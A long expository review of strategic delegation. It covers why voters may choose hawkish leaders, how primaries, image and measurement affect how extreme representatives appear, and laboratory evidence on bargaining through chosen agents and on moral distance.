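War is more likely if citizens have to choose a leader before they know what will be at stake. Suppose the winner of a war will take 40 with probability 0.9 and 60 with probability 0.1. A leader with a bias of 3 would demand 10 in the first case and 16.7 in the second, and an unbiased opponent would fight rather than accept the larger demand. A leader with a bias of 2 would demand 5 in the first case and 10 in the second, and the opponent would accept both. On average, the more biased leader gains his country 8 and the less biased one 5.5, so citizens should choose the more biased leader and accept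 a one-in-ten chance of war. If the chance of the lower stakes is below 80%, they should choose the less biased leader.

Enforceable treaties prevent wars between leaders already in office, but they also make payments possible, which gives citizens a reason to choose hawks. Jackson and Morelli conclude that treaties and payments may therefore be an indirect cause of war.

### Leaders who stay in power

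In the basic model, the two countries meet only once. A leader who stays in office and keeps winning may become less warlike, because he has more to lose. Suppose the dictator with a bias of 2 fights and wins. His country's wealth rises to 140, and he now owns 13.6% of it instead of 10%, so his bias falls to about 1.5. Before the war, he would have attacked an equally rich country if his chance of winning was above 40%. Now he would attack another country with a wealth of 100 only if his chance was above about 58%. Jackson and Morelli see this as a natural limit to the growth of empires.

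Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extend the model to a long-lived leader who may be biased towards or against war. They find that a country able to select its leader will always select one biased towards war, whereas in the one-off game one of the two countries may keep an unbiased leader. War sometimes starts only after a long delay, so many years of peace under a hawk don't prove he was a safe choice.

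When power is unevenly distributed, a country may even select an aggressive leader who eventually takes it to war. Krainin and Slinkman suggest the same could happen in civil wars, where especially disadvantaged rebel groups might pick aggressive leaders to bargain with the government. But a weak rebel group may also end up with an aggressive leader because moderates have left or he has killed his rivals.

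### Legislators with sons of draft age

All of this assumes that leaders respond to their own gains and losses from war. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) tested this assumption with votes on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974. A legislator with a son of draft age had more at risk than one with a daughter of the same age, and whether a child is a son or a daughter is largely chance. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, having a draft-age son lowers the legislator's bias.

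McGuirk and colleagues collected information on 2,287 legislators and their 5,737 children, and used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft. Legislators voted for conscription 58% of the time. Those with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for it than those with draft-age daughters, even when they had the same total number of sons and daughters.

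Legislators' votes also changed when their sons became too old for the draft. Those with sons just over the upper age limit were 18.8 points more likely to support conscription than those with sons just under it, and there was no significant jump at that age for daughters. Among the same legislators over time, support was 12.7 points higher a year after the youngest son passed the limit than a year before. This suggests self-interest, because a legislator who opposed the draft because he had learned what it did to families would still have known this after his own son was safe.

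This is strong evidence that politicians' personal stakes affect how they vote on military matters. But these were votes on how to raise an army, not on whether to start a war, and legislators with draft-age sons were no less likely to side with hawks on questions unrelated to the draft. The study also covers only what politicians do in office, so it doesn't explain why people elect them.

Its results on re-election are more relevant to the second question. During the First World War, when conscription was fairly popular, legislators with draft-age sons were significantly less likely to win re-election. The effect had disappeared by the Cold War, when the draft was much less popular. Voters seem to have punished legislators who voted against public opinion, which is different from wanting legislators more warlike than themselves.

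### Israeli voters after attacks

Israeli elections provide more direct evidence on when people choose hawks. *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (Berrebi and Klor, 2008) compared election results across places and years with different numbers of terror attacks. An attack in the three months before an election raised the right-wing bloc's local share of the vote for the two main blocs by 1.35 percentage points. In an evenly divided town, this would put the right ahead by 2.7 points, and Israel as a whole was closely divided. Berrebi and Klor report that the effect did not depend on which party was in office, so it was not just a protest against the government.

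Attackers may choose times and places with the voters' politics in mind, which makes the effect of attacks on votes harder to measure. *Comment on Claude Berrebi and Esteban F. Klor (2008)* examines how Berrebi and Klor's study dealt with this problem and suggests improvements. *Terrorism and voting* largely avoids it by using changes over time in the range of rockets fired from Gaza. The right's vote share was 2 to 6 percentage points higher within range than outside it. Because the study measures the effect of being within range, it also shows that the threat of an attack is enough to change votes.

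These studies are relevant to why voters choose hawks, but they don't identify the voters' reasons. A strategic voter would accept the same settlement as before the attack and choose a hawk to get better terms. But an attack may also persuade a voter that no settlement is possible, and she may choose a hawk who shares that view. Or she may see hawkishness as a sign of strength. Researchers could separate these reasons by asking the same people, before and after an attack, which settlement they would accept and whom they would send to negotiate it.

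Jackson and Morelli's explanation also requires an opponent who would rather pay than fight. It isn't clear that the groups behind these attacks fit that description, or that Israeli voters thought they did.

### Hawks who make peace

Voters might also want a hawk for the opposite reason, because he can make peace more easily. People often say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that Americans trusted President Richard Nixon's opening to Beijing in 1972 because he was a well-known anti-communist.

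The usual argument is that leaders know more than voters about whether a rival can be trusted. Suppose offering peace is wise half the time. A dove always offers it when it is wise, but also offers it 80% of the time when it isn't. A hawk offers it half the time when it is wise and 10% of the time when it isn't. A dove's offer is therefore wise 56% of the time (0.5/0.9), and a hawk's is wise 83% of the time (0.25/0.3). Voters have good reason to trust the hawk's offer more, but the hawk makes one only 30% of the time, compared with 90% for the dove.

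Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models two countries that don't know whether they can trust each other. In one, voters see how the first round of dealings goes and then choose between a more hawkish and a more dovish party. When trust is low but continued conflict is costly, a moderate leader from the hawkish party is the most likely to begin cooperation. Doves are better at getting the other side to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is more likely to last if a hawk began it.

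In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test whether hawks have an advantage at home. In one, run in 2017, 1,200 Americans read about a fictional President Richards who faced a tense dispute with China over the Arctic in 2027. Mattes and Weeks randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. He then either withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises or left things as they were.

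Mattes and Weeks report that the peaceful gesture raised disapproval of both kinds of president, by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk. When respondents read that China had taken advantage of the gesture, they punished both, but the dove more. When they read that China had responded with friendship, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove still lost support. Respondents were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they saw a hawk who made it as more moderate.

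This is good evidence about how Americans judge a president's actions in office, but participants in the experiment did not choose a president. For the result to help explain why people elect hawks, voters would have to think ahead and want someone whose peace offer they would later trust. The experiment also set how often hawks and doves made peace gestures, and in reality a hawk may never make one.

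A peace agreement also needs the other country's consent. Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that foreign governments value a hawk who has to face voters, because he can win support for a deal at home. In a country without competitive elections, a leader has less need to convince the public, so a dove's eagerness to cooperate matters more. Goldfien finds that an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove at the end of the Cold War (Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev) and between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s (Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat). Both cases are successes, so they can't show how often such pairs fail.

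A hawk may even be useful without holding office. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that a dove has more bargaining power abroad when the opposition at home is hawkish, because a rival will concede more to keep the dove in office. Suppose the rival expects to give up 20 in its next negotiation if it faces a hawk, but only 10 if it faces a dove. It would then concede up to 10 more now if this were certain to save the dove from defeat. This works only if the hawk could plausibly win the next election.

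## Other reasons why representatives are more extreme than voters

A voter may also choose a hawk simply because hawks seem like strong leaders, without considering how rivals will respond. Even if no voter chose a delegate strategically, representatives could still be more extreme than voters because activists control nominations or moderates decline to run. They could also seem more extreme than they are because researchers measure voters' views badly.

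### Looking strong

American presidents often face crises that nobody foresaw at the election, so voters have good reason to judge candidates' character as well as their plans. Friedman (2022), in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, argues that candidates therefore benefit from taking hawkish positions, even unpopular ones, because such positions make them look strong. Friedman considers leaders strong if they vigorously promote the national interest and don't back down when adversaries challenge it.

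Friedman analysed 8,480 responses to the American National Election Studies from 1980 to 2008. In almost every election the median voter wanted defence spending to stay the same. But when people thought one candidate would spend more on defence than the other, they rated that candidate's leadership 0.34 points higher on a four-point scale. They were also more likely to vote for that candidate, after controlling for their party, ideology and own views on spending. Perceived strength accounted for about half of this advantage, although the estimate is very imprecise. Party loyalty had a far larger effect than defence spending on how strong a candidate seemed.

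In a 2021 experiment, 1,000 Americans rated fictional candidates who each held five randomly chosen foreign policy positions. Candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher for strength than those with five dovish ones, but respondents did not agree with them more. Hawkish positions raised the strength score on all 26 issues, while military service made no difference to it. The experiment did not measure whether respondents would vote for the candidates.

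At least one campaign has relied on this effect. In 1960 only 22% of Americans thought the country spent too little on defence, yet John F. Kennedy made a military build-up central to his foreign policy. His adviser Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote that particular positions would directly affect few votes, and that Kennedy should use foreign affairs to improve his image.

The image explanation overlaps with strategic delegation, since voters would also want a negotiator who won't back down. But a voter who only wants a strong leader for emergencies would be happier with one who proved his strength in some other way, without changing spending, while a strategic voter may want a leader who really prefers confrontation, because a rival will concede more to him. Image should also help a hawk when there is nobody to bargain with, such as when a president responds to an earthquake.

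### Primaries, donors and reluctant moderates

American candidates usually have to win a party's primary election before they face the whole electorate. In a closed primary, only people who registered with the party in advance can vote. If these people hold more extreme views than the district as a whole, the candidate they choose may too.

Gerber and Morton (1998), in *Primary Election Systems and Representation*, tested this with House elections from 1982 to 1990. They used scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates members' votes from 0 to 100, and estimated each district's views from its presidential vote. Their basic estimates imply the following gaps between a Democrat and a Republican from districts with the same views.

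| Type of primary | Who can vote | Gap between the parties' members |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | People who registered with the party in advance | 53 points |
| Open | Anyone, choosing a party on election day | 48 points |
| Semi-closed | Party members, plus independents or new voters | 38 points |
| Blanket or nonpartisan | Anyone, choosing among all parties' candidates | 35 points |

Closed primaries are therefore associated with more extreme members, but most of the gap remains under every system. The results are also less consistent within each party, because Republicans from open-primary states were slightly more conservative than those from closed-primary states. When Gerber and Morton used a different measure of members' positions, the effects had the same signs, but only one was statistically significant.

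Activists and donors could have a similar influence. Gerber and Morton review studies that found convention delegates and party caucus attendees held more extreme views than the general public. Bafumi and Herron found that donors were about as extreme as members of Congress. A candidate who needs money and volunteers has a reason to please these people, regardless of the office's powers.

Moderates may also be less willing to run. Suppose policy will be at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 unless someone new wins office and changes it. A person at 5 would gain 3 by moving policy to her own position, and a person at 9 would gain 7. If the burden of campaigning is equivalent to a loss of 5 for each of them, only the person at 9 will run. Andrew Hall argues in *Who Wants to Run?* (2019) that running for office has become more burdensome and holding it less rewarding, which has discouraged moderates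 in particular. This explanation is consistent with the evidence that elections penalise extremists, a pattern that would be odd if most voters wanted extreme delegates.

Parties may also have more to gain from extreme voters than from moderate ones. Goldberg and Lefevere's *The role of policy extremity in issue voting* used a survey of 7,323 voters in ten countries at the 2019 European Parliament elections. It found that people with an extreme position on an issue were more likely than moderates to vote for a party close to them on that issue. Moving towards extreme voters may therefore win votes more reliably than moving towards the centre.

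If these explanations are right, the gap should depend on who can vote in primaries, how candidates raise money and how attractive the job is. A governor who can settle a matter alone should be as extreme as a legislator who has to bargain over it. Voters should also choose a candidate who shares their views if one is available, whereas a strategic voter might still prefer someone else. But a closed primary makes a smaller group of voters the principal, and they may also strategically choose a delegate more extreme than themselves.

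### Radical nominees who move the other party

A party can also nominate a radical to influence its rival's platform. In *Delegation and polarization of platforms in political competition* (2003), Faulí-Oller, Ok and Ortuño-Ortín study two parties that care about policy but don't know exactly where the median voter stands. Each party nominates a candidate whose views are public. The candidates then announce platforms, and the winner carries out hers.

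Suppose the parties are at 20 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere on it, and everyone's loss is the square of their distance from the policy. Candidates who share their parties' views would propose 31 and 69, and each would win half the time. If the first party instead nominates someone at 0, he proposes 22, because he is less willing to compromise for a better chance of winning. His opponent would now lose more from defeat, so she moves to 66. The first party wins only 44% of the time, but its average loss falls from 1,252 to 1,182, because policy is closer to 20 whoever wins.

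If the second party responds with a candidate at 100, the platforms become 25 and 75, and each party's average loss rises to 1,525. Neither party can reduce its loss by returning to a candidate who shares its views, because its loss would then be 1,591.

Faulí-Oller and colleagues prove under fairly general assumptions that at least one party nominates a radical in any equilibrium. But the effect on policy can be tiny. In one numerical example, parties at 25 and 93.5 nominate candidates at about 23 and 100, yet the platforms move only from 39.1 to 39.0 and from 84.7 to 85.9. The theory may explain extreme candidates better than extreme policies.

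Their evidence is also fairly weak. Among the presidential elections from 1876 to 1988 for which estimates exist, they find only one, in 1900, in which both candidates were moderate by the standards of the Senate. Influential activists or a shortage of moderate candidates could explain this pattern equally well.

This is a form of strategic delegation, but the other candidate responds before the election, so it works even if the winner will govern alone. The election result must be uncertain, because a party that is sure to win a seat has no need to influence its opponent's platform. That party could still want a tough delegate for the bargaining that follows.

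### Voting on other people's proposals

*Are Moderates Better Representatives than Extremists?* (Patty and Penn, 2019) considers representatives who can only choose between options that come from other people or from events. It shows that voters tend to prefer such representatives to be more extreme, and that this can polarise the candidates who compete for their votes.

Suppose, for example, that a voter is at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and must choose between candidates at 5 and 9. If the winner could set policy, she would be indifferent. But suppose the winner only votes on whether a bill should replace the existing policy, and the bill and the existing policy are each equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. He votes for whichever is closer to him, so he goes against her wishes only when the midpoint between the two policies lies between his position and hers. This happens 32% of the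 time with the candidate at 5 and 16% with the candidate at 9, because midpoints are more common near the centre. Mistakes by the candidate at 9 also tend to matter less, since two policies with a midpoint near the end of the scale must be close together.

Nobody responds to the representative's views in this example, so it doesn't matter whether other legislators know them. The voter would also prefer a candidate at 7, and chooses the extremist only because he is the better match of the two who are running. Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, preferred an agent with a lower limit even to one who valued the house exactly as he did.

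Uncertainty about a delegate's views can also favour extremists. Gibbs and Judd cite work by Bailey and Spitzer on appointments to a body, such as a court, whose median member determines policy. Suppose a president at 7 on a policy scale is filling the third seat on a court whose other judges are at 4 and 7, and a nominee may turn out to be 3 points to either side of where he seems to be. A nominee who seems to be at 7 could really be at 4, which would put the median at 4. One who seems to be at 10 would be at 7 or beyond, so the median would be 7 either way. The better the president knows the nominees' views, the less reason she has to choose an extreme one. By contrast, a tough delegate chosen for commitment is usually more useful when opponents know more about him.

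### Voters whose views average out

Part of the gap may come from how researchers measure views. Someone who wants the government to take over all health care and ban all abortions has one very left-wing view and one very right-wing view, so averaging them makes her look moderate. A politician who is slightly right of centre on both issues can look like an extremist if researchers count only how often he takes the conservative side.

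Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, asked people to choose among seven policy options on each of 12 issues. The third and fifth options were typical Democratic and Republican positions, the fourth was between them, and the other four were more extreme than either party's typical position. On a typical issue, about 45% of the public chose one of these four and 18% chose the middle option. In a parallel survey, 18% of state legislators also chose the middle option, and they chose the extreme options slightly less often than the public did. But when Broockman averaged each person's answers across issues, the public looked moderate and the legislators looked extreme.

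Careless answers don't seem to explain this. When 515 people took the survey again, their two answers on the same issue correlated at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.13 for answers on different issues. But the legislators were not a representative sample, and Broockman thinks it is too early to overturn the usual view on this evidence alone. Other political scientists still think that many people with mixed answers are genuinely moderate.

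These findings also complicate the argument about primaries. People who said they voted in primaries were slightly less likely than others to hold extreme views on individual issues, but they took their own side's position more consistently. They may therefore want loyal candidates more than extreme ones.

A representative who always votes with the majority of constituents can still look extreme. In *The Delegate Paradox*, Ahler and Broockman give the example of Adam Schiff, a Democratic member of the House from California. They compare his votes on five bills with the views of five constituents from the middle of his district's ideological range. Each constituent took the liberal side on three or four bills, but not the same ones, and on each bill a majority of the five took the liberal side. Schiff voted for all five bills, so he agreed with the majority every time but looked more liberal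 than any of the five. To look as moderate as they did, he would have had to vote against the majority at least once.

Ahler and Broockman used surveys with about 240,000 responses to estimate what a majority in each House district wanted on each bill. Imaginary members who always voted with that majority would still have formed two separate ideological groups, far more polarised than their districts. Real members, especially Republicans, were more polarised still, so the way polarisation is measured explains only part of the gap between members and their districts. Measurement also can't easily explain Matsusaka's finding that legislators mostly followed their own ideology when it conflicted with citizens' preferences.

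The measurement problem also affects some of the evidence for strategic voting. Kedar's main tests mostly used where people placed themselves on a left–right scale, and Broockman found that such placements barely predict support for extreme policies. A Dutch voter who puts herself near the centre and votes for an extreme party may simply agree with it on the issue she cares about most. But this would explain why the Dutch compensated more than the British only if mixed views were more common in the Netherlands.

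### Telling the explanations apart

The best test would offer voters the same candidates and change only the job. For example, researchers could tell some people they are electing a mayor who will set the bus budget alone, and others that the mayor must agree on it with a neighbouring town. Comparing real offices is harder, because they differ in many other ways and voters may choose the same party out of habit.

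Changing the voting rule would be an especially informative test of whether voters choose delegates strategically. Harstad's model, and the contrast between Gibbs and Judd's results and Kang's, suggest that strategic voters would choose a different delegate under a new rule. The explanations based on image, primaries or measurement do not predict such a change.

No one seems to have tested this directly with real voters. The table lists the main tests and the closest evidence so far, some of it indirect.

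| Test | If delegation is strategic | If another explanation is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delegate must bargain or share power | Voters want someone less like themselves | No change, except that voting on others' proposals also favours extremists | Kedar found more compensation where parties share power, but Norway's result is unclear. The DUP also did well in elections to the House of Commons, where it did not share power with its rivals. |
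| The delegate decides alone | The strategic preference disappears | A gap due to image, primaries or a shortage of moderates remains | Voters in Hamman and colleagues' experiment mostly elected cooperative delegates, but there was no comparison group whose delegates had to bargain. |
| Opponents can see the delegate's position | A tough delegate is usually more attractive | No change, and better information about nominees reduces the need for insurance | No direct test with voters. Hidden terms reduced responders' shares in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment. |
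| The rules require unanimity | Voters want someone harder to satisfy | No change | No direct test with voters. Players with more to fall back on did better under unanimity in Miller and colleagues' experiment, but nobody chose a delegate. |
| A candidate with the voter's own views is available | She may still choose someone else | She chooses that candidate if the cause is a shortage of moderates or voting on others' proposals | No direct test in elections that vary whether the winner must bargain. |
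| More people can vote in the primary | No change, unless the new voters want something different | Nominees become more moderate | Gerber and Morton found a smaller gap outside closed primaries, with mixed results for Republicans. |

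## Laboratory bargaining through chosen delegates

In a laboratory, researchers can change a delegate's job while keeping everything else the same, which they can rarely do with elected delegates. They can pay principals according to the deal reached, which gives researchers a good idea of what each principal wants. They can also decide whether the other side sees a delegate's contract, and compare the delegates people choose with delegates drawn at random. This lets them study separately whether tough delegates get more, whether people choose them, and whether both sides lose when people do.

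### Whether a delegate gets a better deal

Fershtman and Gneezy let either side of an ultimatum game use a delegate. Responders got a smaller share when their delegates' terms were hidden, but proposers got a larger share with a delegate than without one, whether the delegate was required or optional.

Proposers probably gain from using a delegate because responders are less inclined to punish a low offer when someone else makes it. Commitment can't explain the gain, because a proposer in an ultimatum game already makes a single offer that he can't improve later, so a delegate doesn't make him any firmer. Suppose there is 100 to divide and responders always accept 50. If they reject 30 four times in ten when the proposer offers it himself, the low offer earns him 42 on average, and he should offer 50 instead. If they reject it only two times in ten when a delegate offers it, it earns him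 56 on average.

This works only if the responder believes there is a delegate. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), responders couldn't check whether there was one, and a significant share of proposers made the offer themselves but claimed to have delegated it.

Delegates can also make proposers more generous. In an experiment reported in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), offers were significantly higher when principals had to hire an agent than when they made offers themselves. Choy and colleagues conclude that the results of delegated bargaining depend on the agent's contract and on the responder's power to reject.

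In the previous example, the agent's offer depends on her contract. If she gets a fee of 5 whenever the responder accepts, she earns 4 on average by offering 30 and 5 by offering 50, so she offers 50. If she instead gets a tenth of what the proposer keeps, she earns 5.6 on average by offering 30 and 5 by offering 50, so she offers 30, as the proposer wants.

Schelling's argument is about a negotiator who can visibly refuse to accept less, so these results about proposers don't test it. Chlaß and Miettinen's commitment experiment comes closer, but its players bargained for themselves instead of sending delegates.

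### Whether people choose tough delegates

In *The Agent-Selection Dilemma in Distributive Bargaining* (Hagmann and Feiler, 2020), principals chose agents who were too aggressive. The chosen agents had more polarised views than potential agents in general. Suppose potential agents value a used car at anything from $8,000 to $12,000, with every value equally likely. Two agents picked at random would disagree by about $1,333 on average. If the seller picks someone who values the car at $11,500 and the buyer picks someone who values it at $8,500, the two agents would disagree by $3,000.

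But people don't always choose the toughest delegate, even when doing so would earn them more. In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, Croson and Mnookin (1997) asked 86 Harvard law students to choose a lawyer for an imaginary lawsuit, which was played as a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One lawyer always cooperated, another never did, and a third followed whatever mix of moves the student specified. If both lawyers always cooperated, each student earned $5, and if neither ever did, each earned $3. If one always cooperated and the other never did, the cooperative lawyer's client earned $1 and the other client earned $7.

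In one version, the students' choices were final, and an aggressive lawyer earned a student $2 more than a cooperative one, whichever lawyer the other side had. In the other version, a student who had chosen the cooperative lawyer could switch before the game began if the other side's lawyer was less cooperative.

| Version | Cooperative lawyer | Aggressive lawyer | Mixed lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
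| Choices are final (40 students) | 7 | 17 | 16 |
| Students can switch if the other side's lawyer is less cooperative (46 students) | 35 | 6 | 5 |

The right to switch removed the risk of choosing a cooperative lawyer. It also removed the reward for exploiting one, because the exploited student could switch to an aggressive lawyer and leave both students with $3. All nine students who had the chance to switch did so.

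Croson and Mnookin report that 80% of students' first choices were cooperative in this version, compared with 39% of moves when choices were final. The paper's figures imply that about 64% of moves were cooperative after the switches, and that students earned $4.28 on average, compared with $3.78 when choices were final. This is still a clear improvement, although the right to switch would have reduced cooperation if students had made the same first choices in both versions.

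Commitment can therefore support cooperation as well as toughness. Schelling's buyer used a visible limit to hold out for a low price. These students could safely hire a cooperative lawyer because they would find out if the other side hadn't done the same. The rules also stopped anyone from changing lawyers once the game began. Otherwise a student could have hired a cooperative lawyer, waited for the other side to hire one too, and then switched to an aggressive one.

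Owners of firms also turned down aggressive delegates in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000). Two firms competed by choosing how much to produce, and each owner could pay a manager for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. The theory predicts that both owners will offer the bonus, but owners rarely did. Their choice was sensible because the managers did not behave as the theory predicts when only one of them had a bonus.

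In the earlier example, two firms each make 40 units and earn 1,600. Suppose one owner offers a manager a bonus of 30 per unit. Whether this raises the firm's profit depends on how much the rival cuts its output. If the rival cuts to 30, as the theory predicts, the manager makes 60 units and the firm earns 1,800. If the rival cuts only to 35, the manager makes 57.5 units and the firm earns about 1,581, less than without the bonus.

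### Choosing someone close to the other side

Psychologists have studied whom groups want as their negotiator, often by asking people to rate candidates. In *Choosing the best means to an end*, Teixeira, Demoulin and Yzerbyt (2011) asked 59 students to rate three people who might represent group A in a coming negotiation with group B. Both groups were fictional. The first candidate agreed with all of group A's position, the second with 80% of it and 20% of group B's, and the third with 60% of it and 40% of group B's.

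Before giving their ratings, some students answered questions about how much influence each candidate would have, others about how well each would defend the group's values and image, and the rest answered no questions. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Questions students answered first | Agrees 100% with own group | Agrees 80% | Agrees 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 2.00 | 4.48 | 6.00 |
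| None | 2.80 | 4.95 | 5.90 |
| Values and image | 3.94 | 6.06 | 5.67 |

Students who had thought about influence clearly preferred the candidate closest to the other side. Thinking about values and image made the other two candidates more attractive, but the most extreme one still came last. The questions about influence may have pushed students towards the candidate most likely to persuade group B, although students who answered no questions gave similar ratings.

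In a second, more realistic experiment, 47 psychology students read about talks with engineering students over a joint ski trip. For some, the talks would cover rooms, drinks and the use of a party room. For others, they would cover the trip's logo, poster and journal. The participants then rated a typical psychology student and one with an engineer's traits and hobbies, such as an interest in chess and sudoku. The engineer-like student scored 6.96 out of 9 and the typical one 5.12 when the talks covered rooms and drinks, but they scored almost the same, 6.05 and 6.14, when the talks covered the logo and poster.

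Teixeira and colleagues think people choose such representatives because the other side is more likely to listen to someone similar to itself. They also describe a study by Morton, Postmes and Jetten of British Conservative Party supporters. Committed supporters preferred a candidate closer to the public over a typical Conservative when the researchers described public opinion as hostile to the party, but preferred the typical Conservative when it was described as favourable.

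A group's relationship with the other side also affects whom it chooses to represent it. Demoulin, Pinto Teixeira and colleagues found in two studies that employees who feel well supported by their organisation prefer representatives who seem close to management. A union whose members feel badly treated may therefore choose a representative who is more distant from management, even if the money at stake is the same.

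These studies don't necessarily contradict Hagmann and Feiler's finding that principals choose aggressive agents, because someone who likes chess and understands engineers may still refuse to give up the best rooms. As in the earlier example of the spending bill, a moderate can be tougher than an extremist. The students in Teixeira and colleagues' experiments also never saw how a negotiation turned out, so their ratings show whom people expect to do well. Researchers could resolve the question by offering people four candidates, one for each combination of close to or far from the other side and quick or slow to concede.

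### Pressure from hawks in the group

A moderate negotiator may become tougher once she has to answer to a group. *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues* (Steinel, De Dreu and colleagues, 2009) reports experiments in which participants acted as sellers for a group. Its members could be hawks, who wanted the seller to compete, or doves, who wanted the seller to cooperate. A minority of hawks was enough to make participants compete. They were more conciliatory only when every member wanted cooperation.

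Participants gave hawks just as much influence when the group could accept the deal by majority as when acceptance had to be unanimous. This is hard to explain with Putnam's account of ratification. In a group of four doves and one hawk, a negotiator who needs only a majority can ignore the hawk, but one who needs unanimity has to satisfy him. Steinel and colleagues conclude that representatives simply pay more attention to hawkish messages than to dovish ones. Participants who generally cared more about other people responded in the same way as those who cared more about themselves.

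Hawks have more influence if they have high status. *Why hawks fly higher than doves* (Aaldering and De Dreu, 2012) found that representatives reached equally poor agreements whether hawks were a high-status minority or a majority of their group.

Competitive bargaining over several issues can lead to a poor agreement because the two sides may miss a useful trade. Suppose a union and a firm are negotiating over pay and working hours. Winning on pay is worth 60 to the union and 20 to the firm, while winning on hours is worth 20 to the union and 60 to the firm. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 40. If the union wins on pay and the firm wins on hours, each gets 60. But they will find this deal only if each side learns which issue matters more to the other, and a negotiator who wants to look tough on everything may hide its own priorities.

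An experiment on negotiations over several issues supports this reasoning. According to *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes* (2018), representatives of dovish groups shared more information and used fewer aggressive tactics than representatives of hawkish ones. They also ended negotiations without a deal less often and reached better agreements.

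This is good evidence that a tough mandate can reduce a principal's own gains, not just the other side's. This effect may not hold if only one side is dovish. *Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (2022), which includes two experiments with 186 and 220 participants, warns that dovish pressure can let the other side exploit a negotiator. Aaldering, Greer and colleagues (2013), in *Interest (mis)alignments in representative negotiations*, describe how even people who usually cooperate may favour the group they represent at its opponent's expense.

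### When both sides choose a delegate

People who bargain face to face in experiments usually reach efficient deals, but real negotiations often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, suggest that this is because the parties in real negotiations usually bargain through agents. In their experiment, using agents substantially increased the share of possible gains that the two sides failed to realise.

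This comparison alone doesn't show whether the problem is principals' choice of agents, because agents might also misunderstand what principals want or have contracts that make them too stubborn. Hagmann and Feiler's experiment is more informative about choice because it compares chosen agents with randomly assigned ones. Both sides did worse with the agents they chose.

Hagmann and Feiler also found that both sides could have done better by choosing a less aggressive agent. If either side could have gained by doing this alone, then each was misjudging its own interests, not just caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

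Rasmusen's model of toughness shows the difference. In the earlier example, both sides choose a toughness of 0.25 and expect $2,000 each, and neither would gain by being gentler alone. If both instead choose agents with a toughness of 0.35, talks fail 70% of the time and each side expects only $1,200. A side that returns to 0.25 while the other stays at 0.35 expects about $1,333. Telling principals about their mistake could solve the second problem, but the first would remain even if they understood it perfectly.

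Croson and Mnookin's results suggest that a different procedure could help with both problems. If each side must announce its delegate and can respond to the other's choice before the talks begin, choosing an aggressive delegate no longer gives a side an advantage over a cooperative opponent. Groups can also choose cooperative delegates when there is nobody to bargain with, as in the public-goods experiment by Hamman and colleagues.

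### Students, strangers and paid delegates

No student in Croson and Mnookin's experiment could earn more than $7, so someone who disliked aggressive lawyers would lose little money by choosing a cooperative one. A company facing a $7 million lawsuit might be less willing to lose money to avoid an aggressive lawyer. But higher stakes could also make people more careful, and Hagmann and Feiler's results suggest that more careful principals might choose less aggressive agents.

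The participants were also usually strangers with no reason to expect to deal with each other again. Croson and Mnookin's students knew exactly how each lawyer would behave and could change lawyers for free. Outside the laboratory, a lawyer's reputation for cooperation takes years to build, and clients may not know about it. A client may discover that the other side has hired an aggressive lawyer only after paying her own lawyer for months of work.

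Most of the economic experiments also gave delegates a reason to be tough by paying them, whereas an elected hawk may believe that a concession would be wrong. It is easier to work out how much a paid delegate will accept, but he is also easier to win over with more money than a hawk with strong convictions.

Experienced politicians may also bargain differently from students. *How Do Politicians Bargain?* reports an ultimatum game that tested whether 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States treat different opponents differently. Researchers could adapt this game to study delegation by asking politicians to choose a colleague to play for them, and telling only some that the other side will see their choice.

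## Whether people become more selfish when others, or machines, act for them

Someone who hires an aggressive lawyer may want a better settlement, but she may also want the lawyer to do things she would be ashamed to do herself. Moral distance is how acting through someone else changes what a person is willing to have done.

Suppose a landlord would ask her tenant for an extra €50 a month if she had to ask in person. Instead she tells a letting agency to get the market rate, the agency asks for an extra €150, and she is content. The tenant would have paid her the €150 too, but she didn't want to ask for it herself. The agency therefore got her more money without making a threat more believable or changing what the tenant would accept.

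Unlike a purely strategic principal, someone affected by moral distance might prefer a delegate more ruthless than herself even when the delegate alone decides the outcome. Researchers can therefore study moral distance with the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has to accept the division.

### Dictators who hire someone else

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly either shared money with a recipient or hired agents to do it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing.

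The principals tended to pick the agents who gave least. Suppose a principal would give $3 out of $10 herself, and can choose among agents who gave $4, $2 and nothing last time. She can hire the agent who leaves her with the most, without telling anyone to give nothing, and agents who want to be hired learn to give less. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, describe the result as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels he is just carrying out orders.

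In the public-goods experiment described earlier, groups elected generous members instead. But those voters chose someone whose decisions would also apply to them, whereas a recipient in the dictator game has no say in choosing the agent.

In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals choose whether to delegate, and found that those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. People who are happy to be selfish in person don't need an agent, so delegation may matter most for people who would otherwise have felt obliged to share.

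### Who gets the blame

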